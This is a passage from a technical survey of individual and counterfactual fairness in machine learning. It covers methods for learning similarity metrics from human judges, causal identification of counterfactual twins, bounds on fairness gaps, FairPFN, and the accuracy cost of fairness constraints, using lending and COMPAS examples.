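People can often recognise that two cases are alike without being able to state a formula for similarity. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, therefore builds a distance measure from the answers of an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter judges whether person a is closer to b or to c (a triplet question) or gives the distance between two people (a numerical question). Numerical questions are much harder to answer consistently.

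Ilvento's method needs few numerical questions because underestimating a distance gives the lender less freedom but doesn't harm the people the Lipschitz condition protects. The method picks one applicant as a reference person and uses the arbiter's triplet answers to sort the others by distance from that person. A few numerical answers then attach distances to points along this order. The method estimates the distance between two applicants as the difference between their distances from the reference person, which can't exceed the true distance, apart from rounding. Sorting 1,000 applicants takes roughly 10,000 triplet questions, while a full table would contain 499,500 distances.

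The estimates can be far too small, though. By raw distance, Dina, who has one unit more income than Adam, is 1 away from him, and so is an applicant with one unit more education than Adam. With Adam as the reference person, the estimated distance between these two is zero, although they are really 2 apart, and the lender would have to give them the same chance. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the problem.

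Ilvento's main results assume that all arbiters agree, never change their minds and give numerical answers consistent with their triplet answers. A relaxed version allows small errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter call some comparisons too close to decide.

Several studies of human judgement use records from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) surveyed people about pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and built their preferences into a classifier. The participants were not people affected by COMPAS, so the paper offers the study as a template and suggests that a real application could ask inmates. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) instead uses risk ratings of individual defendants, because such ratings often already exist. But a risk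 rating is a prediction, and two defendants can have the same predicted risk for reasons that a judge would treat differently.

*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) reports two studies with COMPAS data. In the first, ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants. In the second, 60 people, half Black and half White, said what gap between two defendants' scores would be acceptable. Each judged 200 pairs from their own group, for 12,000 answers in total. The second study is valuable because a judgement of similarity doesn't show how much difference in treatment people would accept. However, every pair came from a single group, so the answers can't show when a Black and a White defendant count as similar. The accompanying materials omit individual responses, so outsiders can't check how much the participants disagreed.

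### An auditor who points at unfair pairs

Objecting to a decision may be easier than measuring similarity. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) describes a learner that makes decisions in rounds while an auditor names the pairs the learner treated too differently, without ever stating a distance. If the auditor's hidden standard is a Mahalanobis distance, the learner exceeds the permitted gap by more than ε in at most O(k²d² log(d/ε)) rounds, where k is the number of options in each round and d is the number of features. This limit doesn't depend on the total number of rounds, so violations of that size eventually stop.

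That auditor has to find every unfair pair, whereas the auditor in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) needs to find only one per round. The auditor's judgments don't have to fit a Mahalanobis distance or even satisfy the triangle inequality, and the standard may change from round to round. The learner adds a penalty for the gap between the predictions for the two people named, then continues with an ordinary learning method. The guarantee is weaker, since violations may never stop, but they make up a shrinking share of the rounds.

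Both methods rely on an auditor who notices a violation whenever there is one, even though a round of 100 applicants contains 4,950 pairs to compare. The auditor could easily spot Ben's complaint. Clara's is harder to spot because her record looks nothing like Adam's, and the auditor would need the causal model to see that the two should count as alike. The learner also corrects its mistakes only after they have harmed real applicants.

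### Learning a distance from examples

Mukherjee and colleagues learn K from people whom somebody has already judged comparable. Their first method, FACE, assumes that comparable people differ mainly in ways that shouldn't count. It finds the directions in which they vary most and removes them from the distance. If the lender supplied pairs of true twins, FACE would find the direction (1, 1, 3), the difference between a man's record and his twin's. If it supplied attribute flips, FACE would find (1, 0, 0), and the new distance would ignore only the gender entry.

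People within real groups also differ in ways that matter, such as their ability to repay. This causes an error that more data doesn't remove. Mukherjee and colleagues bound it by 1/(R − 1), where R compares the irrelevant variation within a group with the relevant variation and noise. At R = 11, the bound is 0.1. At R = 2, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because this kind of error can't exceed 1.

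The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that people call a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^s), where s is the squared distance between the two members of the pair. This probability is 100 percent at s = 0, 54 percent at s = 1 and 9 percent at s = 3. EXPLORE makes less use of large comparable groups than FACE does, but it handles inconsistent groups better.

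The team first tried both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and treated 1,200 popular baby names as comparable. In the original embeddings, European-American and African-American names differed in how closely they were associated with pleasant words. EXPLORE and the most thorough version of FACE each removed five of seven racist or sexist associations. Names suit these methods well because most people would agree that employers shouldn't consider an applicant's name when screening résumés.

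People are harder to sort into comparable groups. For Adult, a widely used set of American census records, Mukherjee and colleagues called two people comparable if they had opposite genders and their annual incomes were on the same side of $50,000. With a distance learned by EXPLORE, the classifier's consistency when recorded gender and race were flipped rose from 0.865 to about 0.99. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both income groups equal weight, fell from 82.9 percent to about 79 percent.

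But nobody judged whether these pairs were really alike, and income was also what the classifier had to predict. If discrimination keeps a woman's pay below $50,000, this definition makes her comparable only to men who also earn less than that, so the learned distance incorporates the discrimination.

### The Bradley-Terry method

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only triplet questions and allow for mistakes in the answers. For example, an expert might look at three chest X-rays and decide whether the first is more like the second or the third in its evidence of pneumonia. The method, published in May 2026, assumes that the expert finds j closer to i than k is with probability

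exp(d²(i, k)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

If the squared distances to j and k are 1 and 3, the expert picks j 88 percent of the time, but only 55 percent of the time if they are 0.1 and 0.3. This rule is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. Olson and colleagues also assume a Mahalanobis distance in which only a few combinations of features affect the distance.

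The algorithm looks for the K that makes the observed answers most probable. It writes K as AAᵀ, which ensures that no squared distance is negative, and adjusts A to reduce the average of

log(1 + exp(−y · [d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)])),

where y is 1 if the expert found k closer and −1 if the expert found j closer. Gradient descent, which improves A in small steps, has no guarantee of working quickly unless it starts near the right answer. A first stage therefore finds a starting point.

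1. For each person i, treat the other people as competitors and each answer as a match over who is further from i. A random walk that favours the winners spends the most time on the people furthest away.
2. Take logarithms of these shares of time. They give estimates of the squared distances from i, up to an unknown constant.
3. Put the estimates for everybody into one table and centre its rows and columns, which removes the constants.
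4. Use an eigenvector calculation to find the A that connects this table with people's features.

Olson and colleagues prove that after T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n, with high probability and under assumptions about how the features vary. The first term soon becomes negligible, but the second shrinks only as the number of people grows. The theorem also assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible triplets. The number of triplets grows with the cube of n, so halving the second term takes twice as many people and about eight times as many answers. The synthetic tests used 120 people and half of all triplets, or about 840,000 answers, which would take an expert more than 2,300 hours at ten seconds each.

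The team simulated all the expert answers from the model using a randomly drawn K, even for datasets about real people. Gradient descent quickly approached the true K in these tests. The team then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated distance and checked them under the true one. They mainly measured how much a classifier's loss grows, on average, when a person moves to a nearby point where the classifier does worse. For the five main datasets, the growth was negligible and the two distances gave results within 1 percent of each other.

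The estimated and true distances agreed much less on the largest ratio of the difference in treatment to the distance between two people, which is the ratio the Lipschitz condition limits. For credit card customers, the largest ratio was 2.47 under the estimated distance and 0.95 under the true one. In one synthetic dataset, the figures were 13.6 and 26.1, so an auditor using the estimated distance would have measured the worst violation at only about half its true size. Olson and colleagues prefer the average measure because a tiny error in a tiny distance can greatly change the maximum. That is a good statistical reason, but an average can't settle Ben's complaint, which is about one pair of people.

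The model also sets the scale of the distances by how consistent the answers are. Suppose two panels usually favour the same person in every triplet, but one answers more consistently. That panel's distances will be larger, so for a fixed L the lender may treat the same two applicants more differently, although neither panel said that this was acceptable. The question about score gaps in *Elicited Adaptation* is a more direct way to find out how much difference a panel accepts.

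### Exact distances, labels and triplets

Triplets are easier for people to answer than numerical questions, but they carry less information. Ehyaei and colleagues measured the difference in *Bridging Causality*. Since recorded data alone can't supply a causal fair distance, they trained neural networks on pairs with exact distances, pairs labelled similar or dissimilar, and triplets. They generated 10,000 samples and repeated the training with 100 random seeds. The table shows how accurately the learned distances identified pairs within a given radius on the Adult dataset.

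| Training information | Accuracy at radius 0.10 | Accuracy at radius 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Similar or dissimilar | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Triplets | 0.619 | 0.805 |

One likely reason for the weak result with triplets is that they show which of two people is closer, but not whether either is within the radius. Telling the network how many background variables to look for, and how to combine them into a distance, improved the results, especially for triplets.

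The team took the training information from a causal model it assumed for the data, not from people. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can recover a distance that is already known. Human judges would make errors and disagree with each other, so results from their labels and triplets would probably be worse than these figures.

### Audits that use nearest neighbours

Auditors who have no agreed measure of the distance between people often compare each person with their nearest neighbours in the recorded features. A common score is 1 minus the average difference between each person's prediction and those of their neighbours. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that this score can change while the classifier stays the same, because small errors in the records can change who the neighbours are.

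Suppose an audit compares Ben with his ten nearest neighbours. The tenth is 0.30 away and the next closest person is 0.34 away, a margin of 0.04. If every record may be wrong by up to ε, the distance between two people may be wrong by up to 2ε, because both records can be wrong. The tenth neighbour could be 2ε further away and the eleventh person 2ε closer. Ben's neighbourhood is certain to stay the same only if the margin is larger than 4ε, so here ε must be below 0.01. Maity proves that no smaller multiple of ε would be enough in general. Each neighbour who is replaced can change Ben's score by up to 0.1.

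Maity tested this by adding random noise to the Adult and COMPAS datasets and a bank's marketing records, with 30 trials per setting. COMPAS had the smallest margins and the least stable scores. Scores based on the median neighbour were more stable than those based on the worst one. An auditor who wants stable results therefore has a reason to prefer the median, even though the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair, including the worst.

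The noise in these tests represented small errors in the records. A change of weights, like the one that made Dina closer to Frank than Adam is, could replace many more neighbours than the noise did. Even with clean records, an audit based on raw features wouldn't be valid, because those features give no reason to compare Clara with Adam.

### Biased judges

Fleisher's first objection to learning distances from people is that people share biases they are unaware of. Averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. If most judges see women as further from a good borrower than equally qualified men, asking a thousand judges will only measure that bias more precisely. The Bradley-Terry method has the same problem because it converges on whatever distance lies behind the answers, fair or not. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases, but Fleisher is mainly worried about implicit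 ones.

Hiding the protected attribute from judges is only a partial solution. In *Elicited Adaptation*, the cards describing defendants left out race, but the task's heading named the group. Fleisher recommends also checking group statistics, which could reveal a bias that pushes two groups apart. This check would help less if the bias concerned something the auditor hadn't thought to record, such as an accent.

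The best reply is to restrict what the judges can decide. A causal fair distance that obeys the triangle inequality can't depend on gender, so judges could influence only the weights on the background values. This protection depends on the causal model, which also comes from fallible people. But experts' formulas do too, so the objection doesn't favor a formula over a panel. Auditors still have a reason to test any distance, for example by showing judges the same pair again with a different gender.

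### Whether the rule presupposes what is fair

Fleisher also argues that nobody can choose a distance without first making moral judgements. Suppose two universities take race into account in admissions. The first prefers white applicants because racism at the university makes it harder for Black students to succeed. The second treats Black applicants as similar to white applicants with higher SAT scores, an adjustment like the one Binns describes. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a suitable distance. We need a prior view about what is fair to say that only the second distance is acceptable, so the condition can't define fairness.

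Dwork and colleagues accept this dependence. Räz explains that they regard choosing a distance as part of defining what fairness means in a particular context. Fleisher considers a similar reply, that a distance is a useful way to combine moral judgements people have already made, and finds it promising where a coherent distance exists.

The reply is stronger than Fleisher allows, because combined judgements constrain new cases. Suppose a panel places Ben 0.05 from Adam, and Adam 0.05 from a third man. By the triangle inequality, Ben is at most 0.10 from the third man, so with L = 1 their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points, even though nobody judged that pair. If the panel finds this unacceptable, it has to revise an earlier judgement. The rule therefore guides the panel, although it can't stop a panel from being consistently unjust.

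### Whether similarity fits on one scale

Fleisher's final objection concerns values that can't be measured on a common scale. An admissions committee compares Bridget and Claire, who have the same school grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee still can't decide between her and Bridget, though it would clearly prefer the new Claire to the old one. Fleisher infers that Bridget must be at a distance of almost zero from both versions of Claire, while the two versions are further apart than that. No distance that obeys the triangle inequality can satisfy all three conditions.

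The argument's weak step is inferring a distance of zero from indecision. Two applicants can be hard to rank because they are so different. If Bridget is 0.3 from each version of Claire, and the two versions are 0.02 apart, the triangle inequality holds. With L = 1, the committee may give Bridget and Claire the same chance, or chances that differ by up to 30 percentage points.

This reply allows a 30-point gap between the chances of two applicants whom the committee can't rank, which seems unfair. Suppose the committee insists that such applicants get chances within one point of each other, and that it still couldn't rank Claire against Bridget if Claire scored 1400 instead of 1300. Claire's chance at either score must then be within one point of Bridget's, so 100 extra SAT points can raise it by at most two points. Allowing distances that break the triangle inequality, as Bechavod and colleagues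 do, doesn't avoid this, because differences between chances still obey it. Fleisher's objection is therefore a real problem for admissions, where many values compete, but it is less serious for a lender that cares mainly about repayment.

Another response is to avoid the hardest comparisons. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that human judges can hardly compare COMPAS defendants fairly across racial groups. Its method ranks people within each group and treats people with the same rank in different groups as similar. In its test, the rankings came from COMPAS scores, not from judges. The method avoids comparing individuals across groups by assuming that equal ranks mean equal merit. It would treat counterfactual twins alike only if people kept their rank when their race changed, which is the assumption ρ = 1 in Silva's example.

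## What observational data can reveal about twins

Equating people who hold the same rank in two groups is a guess about twins, and so are the equations that make Adam's record the twin of Clara's. A lender can use its own files to check these guesses only in part, because two causal models can make the same predictions about all records and every possible experiment but still give the same person different twins.

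### Same data, different twins

Suppose a lender records only each applicant's gender, A, and whether they have savings, X. A is 1 for a man, and X is 1 for someone with savings. U is a fair coin toss, independent of gender. Here are two possible equations for savings.

- No-effect model: X = U. Gender makes no difference.
- Reversal model: X = A xor U, which is 1 when A and U differ. Women have savings when the coin shows 1, and men have savings when it shows 0.

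Under either model, half the women and half the men have savings, so neither observational data nor experiments can distinguish the models. If a researcher could assign gender at random, half of each group would still have savings, and giving people savings would not change their gender. The models differ only in what would happen to the same person if their gender were different, which no experiment can show.

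| Record (A, X) | Twin in the no-effect model | Twin in the reversal model |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

A lender that approves everyone with savings follows the twin rule in the no-effect model but breaks it for every applicant in the reversal model.

The reversal model looks contrived, because gender affects everybody's savings and yet the effects cancel out exactly. Analysts often assume that such coincidences don't happen, and would then choose the no-effect model. In *Bridging Causality*, Ehyaei and colleagues adapt a textbook example where this assumption can't decide between the two models, because both have the same arrows between causes and effects. Each model has three features, and the first is the protected attribute. The third feature is U₃, which is spread evenly between 0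 and N, except that in one model it is N − U₃ for people whose first two features are equal. Both models produce the same data, since N − U₃ is also spread evenly between 0 and N. But the twin of a person with the record (1, 0, 0) is (0, 0, 0) in one model and (0, 0, N) in the other, and N can be as large as we like.

From this example, the paper concludes that if the protected attribute affects any other feature, nobody can estimate a causal fair distance without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. The example shows only that no method can find the right twins in every model from records and experiments alone. The paper doesn't prove that every method fails in every model. If every man had savings, for instance, and nothing hidden linked gender to savings, every woman's twin would have savings too. Nor does one need the exact equations, because different equations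 can agree on the twins. X = U and X = 1 − U, for example, give each person the same twin under both.

The proposition still allows partial answers. Experiments can reveal average effects, and observational data can sometimes bound the gap between twins. People can also label similar pairs, and the same paper uses such labels to train a classifier, ECAPIFY, without a causal model.

### Assumptions that pick out one twin

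The lender's model avoids the problem by assuming additive noise, meaning that each feature is some function of its causes plus a background variable. A rival model could leave women's education at U_E but make men's education 1 − U_E instead of 1 + U_E. Education would look the same in the files because the normal distribution is symmetric, but Dina, who has education 1, would have a twin with education 0 instead of 2. Only the additive noise assumption excludes this rival, since the records are consistent with both models.

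The assumption of additive noise can easily be false. Suppose education equals talent for women and twice talent for men, and average talent is 1 in both groups. Men then average one more unit of education than women, so a method that assumes additive noise adds one unit to every woman's education to find her male twin's. It gives a woman with education 3 a twin with 4, but her true twin has 6. It gives a woman with education 0.5 a twin with 1.5, but her true twin has 1.

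Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, tested what happens when a method for training fair classifiers wrongly assumes additive noise. They applied an earlier method that makes this assumption to artificial data without additive noise. The resulting classifier still treated people unfairly, to a degree that depended on their other features. The same method worked when the data did have additive noise.

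A weaker assumption is invertibility given the attribute. Once we know someone's gender and the other causes of a feature, each value of the feature must correspond to exactly one background value. The doubled-talent model satisfies this, since a man's education divided by two gives his talent. Yes-or-no features usually violate it. If women own a home when a background score between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.6, and men when it exceeds 0.4, a woman who rents could have any score up to 0.6. If scores are spread evenly, her male twin owns a home with probability one third.

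Invertibility alone doesn't determine the twin, because the reversal model is also invertible. We must also assume that a higher background value raises the feature for both genders. For a single continuous feature, twins then hold the same rank in their respective groups. This assumption could be false if employers reward a trait in men and punish it in women. Someone who bargains hard over pay might then rank high among men but low among women.

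Both assumptions need a third, that there are no hidden common causes. Suppose the women in the lender's files are more likely than the men to come from a low-wage region, the lender doesn't record region, and this difference accounts for one of the three units of the income gap. Being a man would then raise Clara's income by two units instead of three. Her twin would have education 1 and income 0, for a total of 1, and the lender would refuse him. Clara's complaint would fail, although the lender's files would be the same.

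Observational data can test some causal assumptions. If noise is additive and there are no hidden common causes, men's education should vary as much around the men's average as women's does around the women's, so a doubled spread among men would indicate the doubled-talent model instead. A causal graph, which shows what affects what but gives no equations, also implies that certain features are unrelated once we hold others fixed, and an analyst can check this in the records.

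A model can pass such tests and still be wrong. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give the example of a graph in which rain and a lawn sprinkler make a pavement slippery. A graph with the arrows reversed, so that slipperiness causes rain, can imply the same patterns. Common sense rules out the reversed graph, but it is a weaker guide to whether schooling affects income more than family background does. They add that many causal assumptions can't be tested with the data at hand, and some can't be tested with any data.

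### Bounds on the gap between twins

A lender that doesn't trust these assumptions can ask how large the gap between twins could be. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) take the causal graph as known but assume nothing about the form of the equations. They study the twin's chance of approval given a profile, which is whatever set of the person's features we choose to condition on. They prove that the data determine this chance unless the profile includes a feature that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. Clara's education and income are both such features, so the data could determine the twin's chance for women of a given age, but not for Clara with her full record.

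When the data don't determine the twin's chance, Wu and colleagues bound it by giving the twin the most and least favourable values of those features. Suppose a lender approves male homeowners with a chance of 80 percent, male renters with 50 percent and female renters with 45 percent. A female renter's twin either owns or rents, so his chance is between 50 and 80 percent, and the gap between their chances is between 5 and 35 percentage points. The lender would certainly breach a legal limit of 3 points and certainly comply with a limit of 40, but the data couldn't show whether it complied with a limit of 20.

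These bounds are wider than necessary. If 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men own homes, the twins of female homeowners can account for at most 40 of the 60 percentage points of men who own homes. The other 20 must be twins of female renters, who make up 60 percent of women, so at least a third of female renters have twins who own a home. The average chance of these renters' twins is therefore at least 60 percent, which raises the lower limit on their average gap from 5 points to 15.

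The bounds don't narrow down the chance that Clara's twin would get a loan. The lender approves some men and refuses others, so that chance could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

Wu and colleagues also use this worst-case reasoning to repair a classifier. Their linear program changes its decisions as little as possible while keeping the worst-case gap below a limit. In their tests on artificial and real data, the repaired classifier met the limit with high accuracy, whereas the three methods of Kusner and colleagues either broke it or lost accuracy. But when the limit applies to full records, any man and any woman who match on the features that gender doesn't affect must get nearly the same chance. Our lender has no such features, so it would have to treat everybody almost alike. Applying the limit to shorter profiles leaves more freedom but protects only the average member of a group.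 *PC-Fairness*, also from 2019, extends the approach to a definition that covers path-specific rules as well.

The graph is often uncertain too, and algorithms that infer graphs from data typically leave the direction of some arrows open. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) show that a single reversed arrow can cause features to be misclassified as effects of the protected attribute, or as unaffected by it. Their method sorts features into definite effects, definite non-effects and possible effects, then takes the worst case over the possible ones. This is much quicker than checking every graph. In their example, eight graphs fit, but three of them cover all the possible sets of effects. The method still relies on the statistical tests that sort the features, and a graph of recorded features cannot include a hidden common cause.

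*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) allows for hidden common causes. Its algorithm samples many sets of equations that fit the data and the graph, calculates the gap under each, and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results. It works with features that have a limited number of values. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true answers.

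They then applied it to the COMPAS risk scores, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. For a woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being a man would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For a woman charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 points. So the data can sometimes show the direction of an effect but give only a wide range for its size.

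For race, the gap between twins was exactly zero, even though African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than others. The zero results from the graph, not the sampling. Rho and colleagues inferred the graph partly from data and partly from background knowledge, and it contains no path from race to the score, not even through prior offences. Under this graph, the whole difference must come from hidden common causes, such as where people live. Someone who believes that policing gives Black people longer criminal records would draw an arrow from race to prior offences, and the zero would no longer be guaranteed. Rho and colleagues still regard the 25-point difference as unfair, and warn that the choice of fairness measure can reverse the conclusion.

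The 95 percent also depends on the algorithm's starting weights, which affect the share of samples each model receives when the data can't separate two models. Collecting more records won't correct a bad choice of weights. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives separate bounds for direct, indirect and spurious effects when there are hidden common causes.

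### Fairness under several models at once

Experts who disagree about the causal model may at least agree on a short list. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, train one classifier to be fair under every model on such a list. They calculate each person's twins under each model and add a penalty to the prediction loss:

max(0, |f(person) − f(twin)| − ε).

If an applicant scores 0.50 and ε is 0.05, a twin who scores 0.52 adds nothing to the penalty, and a twin who scores 0.70 under another model adds 0.15. A weight λ determines how much the penalties count. The team chose the smallest λ at which the classifier stayed within the permitted gap for at least 95 percent of people under all the models.

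The tolerance ε is necessary because exact fairness under several models may leave only classifiers that treat everyone the same. In the savings example, two models are enough to cause this. Under the no-effect model, a woman without savings must get the same chance as her twin, a man without savings. Under the reversal model, he must get the same chance as his twin, a woman with savings. Under the no-effect model, she must get the same chance as a man with savings, so all four kinds of applicant must get the same chance.

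Russell and colleagues tested the method on the law-school survey, using the second- and third-level models of Kusner and colleagues as the competing models. Prediction error grew as they reduced ε. They also predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data under two models that differed in some of their arrows. Even under strict settings, the classifiers were much more accurate than a constant classifier, and their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained classifier as ε increased.

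The penalty was chosen over giving each model a probability and averaging, because a classifier that looks fair on average can treat a person very unfairly under one model, or even under all of them. But the penalty protects people only if the list of models includes one whose twins are close to the true ones. If both rival models in the law-school test omit the same hidden cause, satisfying both does not protect people from unfairness arising from that cause.

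### Limiting how often twins disagree

Chikahara and colleagues try to avoid calculating individual twins altogether. They define the probability of individual unfairness as the share of people who would get a different decision if the protected attribute changed along the paths that somebody has declared unfair. Nobody can measure this share directly, but with a known graph, one can often estimate the approval rate in each of the two scenarios. If these rates are p and q, the share of people with different decisions is at most

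2[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

The expression in square brackets is the share that would differ if the two decisions were independent. Chikahara and colleagues prove that the true share is at most twice this value, however the decisions are related. They train the classifier with a penalty on this expression. When hidden common causes make p and q uncertain, they use the worst values within estimated limits, if such limits are available.

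If both approval rates are 5 percent, the formula gives a limit of 19 percent. Simple counting gives a tighter limit of 10 percent, because at most 5 percent of people can be approved in each scenario. If both rates are 50 percent, as in the savings example, the formula gives 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

The penalty can therefore approach zero only if the classifier approves almost nobody or almost everybody. Chikahara and colleagues correctly present this as the reason their guarantee holds for individuals, but it is also a serious limitation. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 75.0 percent on German credit records and from 83.2 to 75.2 percent on the Adult census records. About three quarters of the people in the Adult records earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be roughly as accurate as the penalized classifier.

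### Learning twins from data

Other researchers have trained neural networks to infer what the causal model would have supplied. One such method, described in *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025), is CLAIRE, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few hidden numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. The aim is to give twins the same compressed description. But a network could reconstruct the savings data equally well with the no-effect model or the reversal model, so which one it uses depends on its design and training, not on the records. In *FairPFN*'s test on the Adult records, a pretrained version of CLAIRE did little better than a standard method for equalising groups.

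To train FairPFN, Robertson and colleagues generated about 1.5 million random causal models, each with a binary protected attribute that has no causes in the model. For each model, they produced a biased dataset and the outcomes that would have occurred if the attribute had no effects. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the unbiased outcomes from the biased data. A lender can give FairPFN its records, mark the protected attribute, and get predictions without further training or a causal graph.

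This is consistent with the result about indistinguishable models, because FairPFN in effect averages over the causal explanations that fit the data, giving more weight to those that were common in its training. For the savings data, its answer would depend on how often the invented worlds resembled the no-effect model and how often they resembled the reversal model. The lender no longer has to state its causal assumptions, but it still relies on the ones built into the training, which are harder to inspect or dispute than a published graph.

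Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on 600 artificial datasets. In 40 percent of them, none of the methods they compared it with was both fairer and more accurate, although some of those methods had access to the true causal quantities. The average effect of the protected attribute on FairPFN's predictions stayed mostly within 0.2 of zero, with the largest errors in datasets of fewer than 250 people. However, these datasets matched the assumptions behind its training. When the protected attribute had causes of its own, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier, and nothing in its output showed that it was no longer making any correction.

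On the law-school data, FairPFN's predictions for twins differed by less than 0.05. For the Adult records, the main text puts the largest difference at less than 0.2, while a figure caption gives 0.75, with an average of 0.01. If the caption is right, the small average hides a difference of 75 percentage points for at least one person. In both tests, the twins came from causal graphs that the researchers assumed, with equations that software fitted automatically. The tests therefore show that FairPFN often agrees with a conventional causal model, but not whether that model is right. In the law-school test, where race was the protected attribute, FairPFN's predictions also became more closely related to sex.

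Training on causal models doesn't make a network fair unless fairness is part of the task. TabPFN, the general-purpose predictor that FairPFN builds on, also learned from huge numbers of synthetic causal models, but only to predict outcomes as they are. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) found that TabPFN was more accurate than the methods they compared it with, but its gains in fairness were moderate and inconsistent. These gains were least reliable when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, as when people with low incomes tend to leave the income field blank.

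## The least accuracy the rule can cost

A lender that has chosen a distance and a causal model still needs to know how much accuracy it will lose by following the rule. A better training method can recover some of that accuracy, but not all of it. The unavoidable part is the excess risk, which is the average prediction loss of the best predictor that obeys the rule minus that of the best predictor overall.

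### The cost of a ramp

The half of the rule about similar people needs no causal model. Suppose everyone with a credit score of at least 650 repays and everyone else defaults. A cutoff at 650 makes no mistakes but breaks the Lipschitz condition. Suppose also that each unit of distance near the cutoff contains the same share r of all applicants.

Let c be the chance of approval at the cutoff itself. At a distance t below it, the condition requires a chance of at least c − Lt, so the lender has to approve some people who will default. On a graph, these chances form a triangle of height c and width c/L, so the share of mistaken approvals is at least rc²/(2L). By the same reasoning, the share of mistaken refusals above the cutoff is at least r(1 − c)²/(2L). The total is smallest when c is ½, which gives

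added error = r/(4L).

The lender reaches this minimum with a ramp of slope L that passes through 50 percent at the cutoff. If 100 credit score points equal one unit of distance and L is 1, the ramp runs from 600 to 700. If 20 percent of applicants have scores in that range, the lender gets 5 percent of all applicants wrong. Doubling L shortens the ramp to between 625 and 675 and halves the error to 2.5 percent.

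The best ramp moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower, the ramp should run from 630 to 730 and give applicants at the cutoff a 20 percent chance of approval. Approved defaulters then make up only 0.4 percent of applicants and refused good borrowers 6.4 percent, so most of the mistakes harm people who would have repaid.

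The rule reduces accuracy most when a cutoff predicts repayment perfectly. Suppose instead that the chance of repayment rises steadily from 0 at a score of 600 to 100 percent at 700. The best cutoff is still 650, but it already makes mistakes, and people close to it are about as likely to repay as to default. The ramp from 600 to 700 adds an error of only r/12, or 1.7 percent of applicants. A lender that needs only a predicted chance of repayment loses no accuracy, because the true chance already satisfies the condition.

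### Averaging a person with their twin

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, found the minimum cost of the twin rule. They assume that there are two groups, that the background values are independent of the protected attribute, and that a person's record determines those values exactly. Each person then has exactly one twin. Let φ(x, a) be the best unconstrained prediction for someone with features x and attribute a, and let x′ and a′ be the twin's values. The best prediction that obeys the twin rule is

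P(A = a) · φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) · φ(x′, a′).

The most accurate prediction the rule allows for a person and their twin is the average of the predictions the two would get without the rule, weighted by the sizes of their groups. People who share one set of background values, u, have only two possible records, a man's and his twin's, and the rule requires a single prediction for both. Because the background values are independent of gender, these people include men and women in the same proportions as the whole population. Their average outcome is therefore the weighted average above, and it is the single prediction that minimises average squared loss. It also minimises log loss, which penalises a prediction more heavily the less probability it gave to the actual outcome.

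The cost follows from a short calculation. Let g be the gap between the twins' expected outcomes at u, and p the share of men. The fair prediction misses the men's expected outcome by (1 − p)g and the women's by pg. The extra squared loss is therefore p(1 − p)²g² + (1 − p)p²g², which simplifies to p(1 − p)g². Since p(1 − p) is the variance of A, averaging over all background values gives

excess risk = Var(A) · E[g(U)²].

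For log loss, the excess risk is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much knowing a person's group A improves predictions of their outcome Y when we already know their background values U. Both excess risks are zero only if twins have the same expected outcomes.

The table applies these results to two populations with equal groups, in which every pair of twins has the same two chances of repaying.

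| Twins' chances of repaying | Fair prediction | Rise in squared loss | Rise in log loss | Best accuracy without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.029 bits | 60%, 50% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.047 bits | 80%, 80% |

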